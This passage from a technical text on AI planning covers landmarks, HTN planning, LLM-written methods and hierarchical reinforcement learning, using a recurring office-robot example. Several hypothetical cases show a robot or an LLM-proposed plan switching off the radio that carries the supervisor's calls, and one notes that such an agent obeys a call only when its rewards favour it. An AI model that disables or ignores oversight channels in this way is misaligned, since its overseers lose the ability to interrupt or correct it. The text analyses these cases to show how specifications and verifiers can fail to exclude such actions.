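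Using landmarks as ordered subgoals made the planner FF faster, sometimes much faster, across eight test domains, and it made another planner, LPG, faster in about half of them. The plans were usually somewhat longer. The program doesn't detect when landmarks conflict, so it may achieve one, switch to another part of the problem and undo the first before using it. It can also lead the planner into a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable.

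The planner LAMA, which won its section of the 2008 International Planning Competition, avoids these dead ends by searching for the original goal throughout. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, describe how it uses landmarks to estimate how far each state is from the goal. For a state *s* reached by a path π, the estimate is the number of landmarks in the set

*L*(*s*, π) = (*L* ∖ Accepted(*s*, π)) ∪ ReqAgain(*s*, π)

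where *L* contains all the landmarks LAMA has found. It accepts a landmark once the landmark holds and the path has already achieved everything ordered before it. An accepted landmark is required again if it has become false and either belongs to the goal or must hold immediately before a landmark that LAMA has not yet accepted.

With the greedy necessary orders alone, the office robot starts with a count of 5. The count after each action of the six-action plan is then 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The first move doesn't lower the count because the robot reaches the mail room but now has to get back to the hall. If the robot steps into the back corridor instead, the count rises to 6, since it has left the hall and gained nothing. A search that follows the count therefore tries the direct route first. The fallen files don't affect the count.

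Landmark counting can mislead a planner when reaching the goal requires undoing a lot of earlier progress, as with Rubik's Cube. Richter and Westphal found that it was not competitive on its own. LAMA alternates landmark counting with a second estimate, based on the length of a plan for the relaxed problem, and prioritizes actions that lead towards the next landmark.

LAMA scored 227 with landmarks and 201 without on the 270 competition problems, each worth up to one point depending on the cost of the plan. When its estimates ignored action costs, it scored 229 with landmarks and 220 without. Much of the benefit in the first comparison therefore came from making up for a weakness in LAMA's other estimate. The planner solved fewer problems when that estimate took costs into account.

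*Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) learns landmarks from previous plans so that they apply to new instances of a problem. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses landmarks in planners that compare actions by simulating many runs.

### Why decomposition is not a general remedy

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. The proof translates each step of a computer with limited memory into a few planning actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input. The result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

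The other half of the proof uses decomposition to show that a program needs only a modest amount of memory to decide whether a plan exists. To check whether *N* actions can lead from one state to another, the program tries every state as the halfway point and runs the same check on each half. It needs little memory because it can halve *N* only about log₂ *N* times. But with *n* atoms there are 2ⁿ possible halfway points, and the program may have to try them all at every level. Splitting the plan therefore replaces the problem of choosing actions with that of choosing subgoals, which is no easier.

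There is probably no fast method that splits every planning problem into a manageable number of easy subgoals. Such a method would quickly decide whether any given problem has a plan, which is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists generally assume that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution. A planner also can't quickly check in advance whether a split will work, because the exact tests for landmarks and their orders are PSPACE-complete too. Even a perfect order may not be enough, since *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* describes problems whose subgoals are serialisable but whose shortest plans are exponentially long.

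Planning is hard in the worst case, but many planning problems are much easier. An agent can quickly solve any block-stacking problem by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. This method doesn't guarantee the shortest plan, which is NP-hard to find.

In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner explain part of this gap with a measure called width. Their search takes time exponential in a problem's width, and they show that width is small in many benchmark domains when the goal is a single atom. For goals with several atoms, they use the same search to achieve the atoms one after another. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) extends the measure to whole decompositions, rating each by the largest width among its subproblems.

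*Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) likewise finds that a fair number of benchmark domains have goals that a planner can achieve independently. It also proves that independence alone does not make planning easier, because each goal may still be hard to reach. Even for very simple actions, researchers do not fully know which planning problems are easy and which are hard. Bylander left open the exact complexity of planning when each action has one precondition and one effect, and Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) are still working on it in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

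If a planner cannot find good subgoals by itself, a person who knows the domain can often supply them, as designers of task hierarchies do.

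## Task hierarchies and what they allow

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a designer specifies how large tasks may break into smaller ones, and the planner searches among the resulting plans. A classical planner is given a goal, which is a condition to reach, whereas an HTN planner is given a task to carry out. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) illustrates the difference with a house. Buying one achieves the goal of having a house, but it does not carry out the task of building one. A round trip to New York is also hard to state as a goal, because the traveller ends up where they started.

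### Tasks, methods and solutions

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) reduced the formalism to a few definitions. An HTN planning problem is a tuple ⟨L, C, O, M, *c*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ⟩. L is the set of atoms and *s*ᵢ is the initial state. O contains the primitive tasks, which are the actions of classical planning, with preconditions, add lists and delete lists. C contains the compound tasks, which the agent cannot execute directly, and *c*ᵢ is the initial compound task. M is the set of methods, each of which pairs a compound task with a task network that may replace it.

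A task network is a triple (*T*, ≺, α), where *T* is a non-empty set of tasks, ≺ is a partial order that specifies which tasks must come before others, and α gives each task its name. Tasks and names are separate so that the same action can occur more than once in a plan.

In one decomposition step, the planner picks a compound task *t* and a method for it, then replaces *t* with a copy of the method's network (*T*ₘ, ≺ₘ). The new set of tasks is (*T* ∖ {*t*}) ∪ *T*ₘ. The new tasks keep their own order ≺ₘ. If *x* ≺ *t*, then *x* must come before every task in *T*ₘ, and if *t* ≺ *x*, then *x* must come after all of them.

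A task network is executable if all its tasks are primitive and at least one ordering of them compatible with ≺ is an executable classical plan. A solution must be executable in *s*ᵢ and derivable from *c*ᵢ by decomposition.

For the office robot, eight methods are enough. An arrow means "before".

| Compound task | Method or methods |
|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | open the office → leave the parcel |
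| Open the office | fetch the key → *unlock the office door* |
| Fetch the key | reach the mail room → *take the key* → return to the hall |
| Reach the mail room | *go directly to the mail room*; or *enter the back corridor* → *go on to the mail room* |
| Return to the hall | *return directly to the hall*; or *enter the back corridor* → *go on to the hall* |
| Leave the parcel | *enter the office* → *put the parcel on the desk* |

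The tasks in italics are primitive. The planner starts with "deliver the parcel" and can proceed as follows:

| Task replaced | Task network afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | deliver the parcel |
| 1. Deliver the parcel | open the office → leave the parcel |
| 2. Open the office | fetch the key → *unlock the office door* → leave the parcel |
| 3. Fetch the key | reach the mail room → *take the key* → return to the hall → *unlock the office door* → leave the parcel |
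| 4. Reach the mail room | *go directly to the mail room* → *take the key* → return to the hall → *unlock the office door* → leave the parcel |
| 5. Return to the hall | *go directly to the mail room* → *take the key* → *return directly to the hall* → *unlock the office door* → leave the parcel |
| 6. Leave the parcel | *go directly to the mail room* → *take the key* → *return directly to the hall* → *unlock the office door* → *enter the office* → *put the parcel on the desk* |

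Step 2 shows the inherited order. "Open the office" had to come before "leave the parcel", so both tasks that replace it must too. The result is the familiar six-action plan. The planner had a choice of method at steps 4 and 5, so it can derive four plans, with six, seven, seven and eight actions. All four are executable, so they are all solutions.

### What the methods exclude

A classical planner accepts any executable sequence that ends with the parcel on the desk, but the HTN planner accepts only these four. No method contains the action of restacking the files or switching off the radio, so decomposition cannot produce a plan that includes either. This rules out the plan in which the robot restacks the files on its way back, even though that plan delivers the parcel and leaves the hall tidy.

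Erol and colleagues treat this as a reason to use HTNs. In their example, an agent without a driving licence wants to get to New York. A classical planner might have it learn to drive and take the test first. A user who finds that unacceptable can write the method for driving so that it applies only if the agent already has a licence.

The methods limit which actions a plan can include, but they don't prohibit effects such as the files falling. The robot's methods include the direct route, so the files fall in three of the four plans. A designer who wanted the files to stay up could delete the two direct-route methods, which would leave only the eight-action detour.

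Methods can also exclude sensible plans. Suppose the office door is already open when the robot sets out. A classical planner sends the robot straight in, but the HTN planner still sends it to the mail room, because the only method for "open the office" includes fetching the key. Fetching the key then works like an explicit order rather than an instrumental subgoal. The designer can fix this by adding a second method for "open the office", whose only step is a dummy action with the precondition "door unlocked" and no effects. In the formalism of Erol and colleagues, every task of reaching a condition automatically has such a method.

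A plan can also fail in the opposite way, by following the methods without achieving their purpose. If the designer forgets the step "put the parcel on the desk" when writing the method for "leave the parcel", the robot stops in the office with the parcel in its gripper, and the plan still counts as a solution. To prevent this, Geier and Bercher suggest adding an artificial last action whose precondition is the goal condition.

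How much a hierarchy excludes depends on how specific its methods are. Erol and colleagues show that any classical problem can be rewritten as an HTN problem with one compound task, "act". Each action has a method "do this action, then act", and one more method lets the agent stop. Together these methods generate every possible sequence of actions, so the hierarchy excludes none of them.

Methods can also express requirements that no classical problem can. Suppose a receptionist robot has a task "look after visitors" with two methods, "hand out a badge → look after visitors → collect a badge" and "hand out a badge → collect a badge". The plans are exactly those in which the robot hands out some number of badges and then collects the same number. A classical problem with these two actions cannot have exactly these solutions, because its finitely many states cannot represent every possible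 number of badges.

### Why no program can always tell whether a plan exists

Given enough time, a program can always decide whether a classical problem has a plan. Because HTN planning is more expressive, no program can do so for every HTN problem. Erol and colleagues proved this with context-free grammars, and Geier and Bercher repeated the proof for their simpler definitions.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with strings of symbols until only letters remain. Methods have the same form, with compound tasks as the replaceable symbols and actions as the letters. No program can decide, for every pair of such grammars, whether they can produce a string of letters in common. The proof that hierarchical planning is undecidable turns this question into a planning problem.

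The initial task decomposes into the start symbols of the two grammars, with no order between them, followed by a "finish" action. Each start symbol then decomposes into a word of its own grammar. For every letter there are two actions, one for each grammar. For the letter *a*, they are:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write *a* (first grammar) | first grammar's turn | second grammar's turn; *a* written | first grammar's turn |
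| Match *a* (second grammar) | second grammar's turn; *a* written | first grammar's turn | second grammar's turn; *a* written |

"Finish" requires that it be the first grammar's turn, as it is at the start. A plan must therefore take one letter from each word in turn. If both grammars produce *ab*, the plan is write *a*, match *a*, write *b*, match *b*, finish. If the second produces *ba*, its first action requires *b* to have been written, but the first grammar has written *a*, so no ordering is executable. The planning problem has a solution exactly when the grammars share a word, so a program that decided whether a plan exists would also decide whether two grammars share a word.

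A program can still try longer and longer derivations, and it will find a plan if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever. In classical planning, a finite set of states guarantees that the search ends, because a plan that visits the same state twice can always be shortened. That argument fails for HTNs, where a task may require the agent to visit the same state many times, as the receptionist robot does with its badges.

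### Restrictions that restore decidability

The proof needs two ingredients. A compound task must be able to contain itself, directly or through its subtasks, and the planner must be able to interleave the subtasks of different tasks. Removing either one makes plan existence decidable. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015), in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning*, worked out how hard the problem then is. For problems without variables, the results are:

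| Recursion | All tasks totally ordered | Partial order allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Only through the last task of a method | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unrestricted | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

EXPTIME and EXPSPACE stand for time and memory exponential in the size of the problem. NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed answer in exponential time.

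With a total order, each task finishes before the next begins. The only relevant fact about a task is therefore which states it can lead to from each starting state. A program can record this in a table, which is finite because the number of states is finite. Without recursion, every series of decomposition steps ends, but the plans can still be very long. Suppose there are twenty compound tasks, where the lowest decomposes into two copies of an action and each of the others into two copies of the next one down. The plan for the top task then has 1,048,576 actions.

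The office robot's hierarchy is totally ordered and has no recursion, so it belongs to the easiest class in the table. That class is still as hard as classical planning in the worst case. Variables make most of the classes exponentially harder, although Alford and colleagues found that the increase is often smaller if the methods mention no specific objects.

### Task insertion

Geier and Bercher restored decidability by changing what counts as a solution instead of restricting the methods. After decomposing the initial task, the planner may insert any primitive tasks anywhere in the network and add ordering constraints, and the result only has to be executable.

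Task insertion is meant to answer a common criticism of HTN planning, that an agent cannot respond to situations its designer did not foresee. Suppose a chair is blocking the office door and the delivery robot is able to move it. If no method includes moving the chair, the HTN problem has no solution. With insertion, the planner can add "move the chair" to the plan, and the robot can make the delivery.

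Insertion makes the problem decidable because it makes recursion unnecessary. If a compound task contains itself further down the decomposition, the planner can cut out everything between the two occurrences and reinsert the lost actions by hand. Once it has removed all such loops, the decomposition is at most |C| levels deep and contains at most *b*^|C| tasks, where *b* is the number of tasks in the largest method. Before each of these tasks, the planner needs to insert at most 2^|L| actions, since a longer stretch would visit some state twice. If any solution exists, there is therefore one with at most

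*b*^|C| · (2^|L| + 1)

tasks, and a program can check every network up to that size. For the office robot, with *b* = 3, six compound tasks and eleven atoms, the limit is 1,493,721 tasks, although the shortest solution has six. Geier and Bercher conclude that exponential memory is enough to decide the problem. They did not look for the exact complexity.

Insertion also allows actions that the methods had excluded. The robot may now restack the files or switch off its radio. In a poster on the same work, Geier and Bercher explain that HTN planning specifies what must not be in a plan, while planning with insertion specifies what has to be in it. A planner that looks for short plans will insert only actions that help, but switching off the radio could help if the model allows the supervisor's call to interrupt the delivery.

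A designer can get some of the flexibility without insertion by writing more methods. A third method for "return to the hall", consisting of "return directly to the hall" and then "restack the files", allows the tidy plan without letting the agent interfere with the radio. But the designer has to anticipate the files, the chair and everything else that might get in the way. The agent cannot follow any plan the designer overlooks, whether it is harmful or useful.

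### Checking a given plan

VAL only has to work through a classical plan once to check it. An HTN plan must also be derivable from the methods, which is much harder to check. Behnke, Höller and Biundo proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (2015) that this problem is NP-complete, even when the sequence is already known to be executable, so no known method is fast in every case.

Checking a plan against a task network is hard because the checker must work out which task each action belongs to. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with only two distinct actions, no preconditions or effects, and no compound tasks. The network in this case consists of several chains, with a fixed order within each chain but none between them. The checker has to decide whether the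 chains can interleave to give exactly the observed sequence. When an action occurs in many chains, each occurrence in the sequence could come from any of them, and a wrong guess may show up only much later.

If all the tasks are totally ordered, checking whether a plan came from the approved methods is equivalent to checking whether a grammar generates a given sentence, which standard parsing programs can do in polynomial time. Checking is also easy if the planner outputs the decomposition along with the plan, since a program can then go through it step by step. It is hard when the tasks are partially ordered and an observer sees only the agent's actions.

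### Language models that write heuristics

Writing a complete set of methods takes a lot of expert work, and researchers have tried to reduce that work with language models. In the least risky approach, people write the methods and the model writes only a search heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains.

*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) tested such heuristics on 180 problems from seven domains with totally ordered tasks. The planner solved 143 using one model and one search algorithm per domain, both chosen in advance on the smallest problem. Two standard heuristics in the same planner solved 132 and 130. The 143 is slightly generous, because it counts the best of the chosen model's heuristics on each problem. Choosing the model and algorithm with hindsight too raises the total to 155, compared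 with 153 for the best configuration of PANDA, the strongest existing HTN planner.

Only 482 of the 928 heuristics that the models wrote solved any problem. But a bad heuristic cannot make a plan wrong, because the planner still applies only the given methods and checks every precondition. It also never discards a possibility because of its estimated cost, so a misleading estimate only slows the search.

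### Language models that write methods

When a model writes the methods, every solution is still formally guaranteed to be derivable from them, but this guarantee means less because the methods are whatever the model wrote.

Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, used a language model to turn planning problems described in English into formal models. With the baseline prompt, their program could read about 36% of the outputs for both classical and hierarchical models. However, 20% of the classical models had valid syntax, compared with 1% of the hierarchical ones.

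Syntax errors are easier to notice than missing steps. Puerta-Merino and colleagues also describe a method for moving a block to the table that left out the step of unstacking it. The planner found a plan and reported no error. This is the same fault as the forgotten "put the parcel on the desk". The standard definition of a solution does not rule it out, because it treats a compound task as only a name. Some formalisms give compound tasks preconditions and effects. *More than a Name*, by Bercher, Höller and colleagues, discusses criteria for checking whether the methods in these formalisms do what the task is meant to do.

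*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) checks effects during planning. It works like an ordinary HTN planner until it meets a compound task for which no method works. It then prompts ChatGPT for a sequence of actions that carries out the task, supplying the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the full list of actions. After every decomposition, whether it came from a person or from ChatGPT, the planner adds a verifier task, a dummy action whose preconditions are the intended effects of the compound task. If they do not hold, the planner rejects the decomposition.

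Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the planner in three domains by removing one method at a time, or all the methods for one task. The planner found a plan in every case within five attempts. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still generated sequences of actions, but the verifier tasks rejected them all. The handwritten methods also needed verifier tasks because, although they were correct on their own, mixing them with ChatGPT's decompositions sometimes gave plans that failed to carry out the task.

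The planner queries the model again each time it meets a similar task. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025) have the planner learn a method from each successful answer. If ChatGPT explains how a drone can rescue Maria, the learner replaces the names with variables and works backwards from the intended effects to find the preconditions, much as one computes PLANEX's kernels. The planner can then plan John's rescue without another query. In two domains, the planner made fewer queries and solved at least as many problems as before. The learned methods contain only actions, so they cannot be recursive, and a method learned from a place with two survivors rescues exactly two.

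In both systems, the verifier tasks guarantee that the plan achieves the intended effects. They do not limit how it does so. Suppose the office robot has no method for "fetch the key", and the model proposes:

*switch off the radio* → *go directly to the mail room* → *take the key* → *return directly to the hall*

Each action is applicable, and the robot ends up in the hall with the key. If those are the intended effects, the verifier task accepts the sequence. As with task insertion, a plan may now include any action the robot has. Xu and Muñoz-Avila's learner would also store the whole sequence as a method, so the robot would switch off its radio whenever it used that method to fetch a key.

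A designer could omit the radio switch from the list of actions sent to the model, or add "radio on" to the effects that the verifier task checks. Omitting the switch rules that action out of the model's answers. The added check would miss a robot that switches the radio off and then on again before the verifier task runs.

The guarantee is weaker still when a language model also carries out the primitive tasks. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025), in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, use a hierarchy to guide a language-model agent through jobs such as booking a trip. Handwritten hierarchies improved the agent's results on four benchmarks, and a model of 20 or 70 billion parameters with them could outperform one of 120 billion without them. Hierarchies written by language models helped less. Each primitive task is an instruction such as "write flight to notes", which the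 agent can carry out by writing and running any code. A language model then judges whether the step is complete. The hierarchy therefore fixes the order of the steps without limiting what the agent does in each one, and no formal check confirms the effects.

Jacopin, Jacopin and Takahashi (2026), in *HTN Planning as a Coordination Layer for Multi-Server MCP Tool Orchestration*, instead tie each primitive task to one call to an outside tool. An HTN planner produces the whole sequence of calls before a separate program executes any of them. In their main demonstration, an eight-step plan gathered data on breast cancer from seven biological databases. Its three runs necessarily made the same calls in the same order, because they all replayed one stored plan. Jacopin and colleagues did not run a language-model agent for comparison.

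More usefully, an expert can read the plan before it runs. This helps even if a language model wrote the methods, as it can in a companion system by the same researchers. A reader would see "switch off the radio" in the list of steps and could refuse to approve it. Reading the plan helps less with errors in the data, because the planner works with placeholders for results that do not exist yet. In one of their examples, the program takes the first search result as the disease to investigate. If that result is wrong, the remaining steps can run exactly as approved and collect data on the wrong disease.

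## Options as actions that last many steps

An HTN plan is a sequence of actions, and a single fumbled key can ruin it. Reinforcement learning has a different kind of large step, the option, which specifies what to do in every state the agent may meet until the step is over. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed options as a minimal extension of the MDP that lets an agent learn and plan with courses of action of any length. An option has three parts:

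- The initiation set *I* contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The policy π chooses the actions while the option runs.
- The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

The office robot could have an option "fetch the key". The robot can start it in the hall without the key, or in the mail room with or without the key. The option's policy is to go directly to the mail room, take the key if it is still there, and return directly to the hall once the robot has it. The option ends when the robot is in the hall with the key, so β is 1 in those states and 0 in all others.

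Korf's macro-operators are options whose policy follows a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. A single action is an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

An option can end without succeeding. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot whose option for docking with its battery charger ends when it has docked or when it loses sight of the charger. Designers may also want an option to time out. A timeout depends on how long the option has been running, not just on the current state, so the framework allows policies and termination conditions that use the full history since the option began.

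### Choices of varying length

An agent that runs each option to its end chooses options at irregular intervals. Sutton and colleagues show that its decision problem is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), which is like an MDP except that the chosen actions can last different amounts of time. Once an option starts in a given state, its policy and termination condition, together with the MDP's transition probabilities, determine how likely it is to end in each state after each number of steps, regardless of what happened before it started. While an option is running, however, the state alone does not determine what the agent does next. For example, a robot arm holding a cup just above a table may be running an option to pick the cup up or one to put it down.

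To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of its outcome. The reward part of the model is the expected discounted reward while the option runs:

*R*(*s*, *o*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ]

Here *k* is the number of steps the option takes, which may vary from run to run. The transition part combines where the option ends with how long it takes:

*p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(*o* ends in *s′* after *k* steps)

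These numbers add up to less than 1 when γ is below 1, because an outcome counts for less the later it comes. The best value an agent can achieve by choosing among its options then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the values of later states:

*V*(*s*) = maxₒ [*R*(*s*, *o*) + Σₛ′ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *o*) *V*(*s′*)]

The value of a state is what the best option earns while it runs, plus the discounted value of the state where it ends.

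Suppose the office robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until the parcel is on the desk, with γ = 0.9. It has two options, "fetch the key" and "deliver", and "deliver" consists of unlocking the door, entering the office and putting the parcel down. Each option takes three steps and earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The second starts three steps later, so its value is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729, and the total is

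−2.71 + 0.729 × (−2.71) = −4.69

Adding up the six single steps gives the same result.

If the robot fumbles the key one time in ten, "fetch the key" takes three steps in 90% of runs, four in 9%, and so on. The reward part becomes −2.79 and the discount 0.721, for a total of −4.74. The planner needs only the reward part and the discount, so it does not have to consider each possible series of fumbles.

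The summary leaves out what happens along the way. If the option also restacked the files before it ended, its model would show the files standing and the penalty for one more step. Unless the state or the reward records the fall, a planner using this model has no information that the files were ever on the floor.

### Planning from room to room

Sutton and colleagues tested options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move up, down, left or right. It moved in the intended direction two-thirds of the time, and in one of the other three directions otherwise. It had eight ready-made options, one for each of the two exits in each room, and an accurate model of each option.

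The planner used value iteration. It started with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other cell, then repeatedly recalculated all the values with the Bellman equation. With single actions, correct values spread outwards by one cell per pass, so most cells still had a value of 0 after two passes. With the hallway options, values spread by a room at a time, and after two passes the planner had a complete optimal policy. Each pass also took less computation, because the planner compared two options in each cell instead of four actions.

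This was a favourable case because the goal was a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, no hallway option led to it, and the planner needed the single actions as well. Values spread one cell per pass until they reached a hallway, then one room per pass. They were close to correct everywhere by the fourth pass.

In another experiment, the agent had no models and learned from experience. Options helped it reach the goal much sooner, even on the first attempt. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could find the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

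If the option models are correct, the agent achieves the value it has planned for, but that value may be lower than the best possible one because the best policy may not be a combination of the given options. Adding all the single actions makes the best possible value achievable, but it also allows everything the options had excluded. If none of the robot's options switches off the radio, the robot cannot do so until someone adds the single actions. Task insertion similarly lets an HTN planner use actions that appear in no method. More options can also slow planning, as Hauskrecht and colleagues showed in 1998 for value iteration when its initial values are too high.

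### Ending an option early

An agent that always finishes its options may miss a better choice along the way. To avoid this, it can compare the value of continuing with the current option, *Q*(*s*, *o*), with the value of choosing again, *V*(*s*), at every step. If continuing is worth less, it interrupts the option and chooses again. Sutton and colleagues prove that interruption never lowers any state's value, and that it raises the value of every state from which the agent has some chance of interrupting an option.

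In the main example, an agent crosses an open plane using seven options, each of which takes it straight toward a fixed point. These points are called landmarks, but a plan does not have to pass through them. If the agent finishes every option, it takes 600 steps to arrive. If it can interrupt options before they finish, it cuts the corners and takes 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425.

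In another example, the agent must move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1 and another brings it to rest at position 2. Without interruption, the mass has to come almost to a halt halfway, and the journey takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 when the agent can interrupt options. Stopping at position 1 is an instrumental subgoal that the task doesn't require, and the agent drops it as soon as switching to another option has a higher value.

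The same rule helps when the cleaner unlocks the office while the robot is in the mail room without the key. PLANEX took the key anyway in this situation. The office robot needs four more steps to deliver the parcel if it finishes the option "fetch the key", for a value of −3.44, but only three if it interrupts the option and returns to the hall at once, for a value of −2.71.

This kind of interruption depends only on the agent's own values, so a call from the supervisor ends an option early only if the rewards make obeying worth more than continuing.

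### Subgoals as values of stopping states

A designer can specify a subgoal for an option and let the agent learn the policy instead of writing it by hand. Sutton and colleagues assign a value *g*(*s*) to each state where the option may stop. The agent then learns the policy that maximises the reward collected before stopping plus the discounted value of *g* where the option stops. For a hallway option, *g* is 1 at the target hallway and 0 at the other hallway and everywhere else outside the room. An agent that moved at random learned accurate values for all eight hallway options this way.

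Within the option, only *g* accounts for what happens after it stops. If *g* overstates or understates how useful a stopping state is for the task, the option will further the subgoal but harm performance on the task.

Suppose a designer wants to be sure that "fetch the key" brings back the key. The designer lets the option stop whenever the robot is back in the hall, and sets *g* to 0 if it has the key and −100 if it does not. One day the robot's gripper is damaged by the time it reaches the mail room, and it now catches the key only one time in ten. Meanwhile a porter has arrived in the hall who will unlock the office on request. From the hall, the robot will need three more steps with or without the key, so both stopping states are really worth −2.71. The robot, still in the mail room, has two courses open to it:

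| | Keep trying for the key | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the option | −5.74 | −91.00 |
| Value to the task | −6.89 | −3.44 |

Under this option, the robot keeps trying to get the key, although the parcel would arrive much sooner if the robot went back and asked the porter. If *g* were −2.71 for both stopping states, the robot would give up at once. The key was only a means to deliver the parcel, but within the option, getting it is a goal in itself. The interruption rule can correct the mistake if the robot can also choose "return directly" as a single action and has accurate values for the whole task.

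### Hierarchical and recursive optimality

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 1999) builds hierarchies from subgoals of this kind. Each subtask in MAXQ has a condition for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a "pseudo-reward" for each state where it may end. The pseudo-reward plays the role of *g*. The designer specifies all three parts, and the agent learns a policy for every subtask.

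Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid that has to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. The task divides into "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger", and both use a smaller subtask, "navigate". The value of starting subtask *a* as part of a larger task *i* has two components:

*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*)

*V* is the reward the agent receives during *a*, and *C* is the reward it receives afterwards until *i* is complete. Suppose the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from there. Each action gives a reward of −1 and a delivery adds 20. The trip takes ten actions, including the pick-up and drop-off, so the total reward is 10. MAXQ stores this as −1 for the first move, 0 for the rest of the navigation, −1 for the pick-up and 12 for everything after that. Because these components are separate, the values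 for "navigate" don't depend on where the passenger is or wants to go. The agent learns "navigate" once and uses it both to reach the passenger and to reach the destination.

This independence has a price, which Dietterich explains by distinguishing two standards:

- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest return of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
- A policy is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses.

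The two standards differ in a small maze. A robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one, receiving a reward of −1 for each move. The wall between the rooms has an upper and a lower door. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower door. The hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the left room" and "go to the goal", and the pseudo-reward is 0 at both doors.

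The recursively optimal policy leaves the left room by the nearest door. If the robot starts two moves closer to the lower door, this policy takes two fewer moves in the left room than going through the upper door would, but four more in the right room. The hierarchy also allows policies that always use the upper door, which take two fewer moves in total from that starting point. They are not recursively optimal, because they take longer than necessary to complete the subtask "leave the left room".

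Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 and −6 makes the recursively optimal policy the best one overall, but the designer has to know the solution for the right-hand room to find those numbers. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed a method in 1995 that starts with guesses and corrects them by solving the problem repeatedly. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

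Parr and Russell's *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* avoids the problem by not giving subtasks their own values. A designer writes a partial program, called a hierarchy of abstract machines. Each machine can take an action, call another machine, stop and return control to its caller, or reach a choice point, where the agent decides what to do next. The agent learns to make these choices from the reward for the whole task. In the maze, a machine could tell the robot to leave the left room and then go to the goal, with each move left as a choice. The robot's choices in the left room would then take into account the consequences of using the lower door, so it would learn to use the upper door whenever that is better overall.

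| Framework | What the designer supplies | What the agent learns | Standard reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with fixed policies | a complete policy for each option | which option to choose | hierarchically optimal |
| Abstract machines | a program with open choices | what to do at each choice point | hierarchically optimal |
| MAXQ | subtasks, with ending conditions and pseudo-rewards | a policy for every subtask | recursively optimal |

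Parr and Russell tested their method on a network of hallways with obstacles, which had about 3,600 states. Their program left open which direction to take at each intersection and which of four strategies to use at an obstacle. Finding the best policy the program allowed took 185 seconds, plus 866 seconds to set up the reduced problem, compared with 4,544 seconds to find the best policy without the program. When the agent learned from experience, it took 270,000 steps with the program to reach a level of performance that took 9,000,000 steps without it. Parr and Russell point out that the speed-up reflects the knowledge in the program.

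A badly written subtask can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than lengthening its route. In Dietterich's example, the robot in the maze can also move west, back into the left room, and the designer writes the right-hand subtask like the left-hand one, so that leaving the room counts as success. From most cells in the right room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot leaves. It then has to leave the left room again, and it goes back and forth forever without reaching the goal, even though each subtask succeeds every time. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and warns that they can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

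### How agents discover options

In the systems above, a person chooses the subgoals. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) surveys methods that let agents find their own.

Some methods look for bottlenecks, which are states, such as doorways, that connect one large region to another. One method compares successful attempts at a task with failures and picks the states that occur mainly in the successes, but it works only after the agent has solved the task several times. Another builds a graph of all the states and counts how many of the shortest paths between other states pass through each one, which is impractical when there are very many states. Unlike a landmark, which must hold in every plan for a particular goal, a bottleneck lies on the way to many goals, so it often stays useful when the goal changes.

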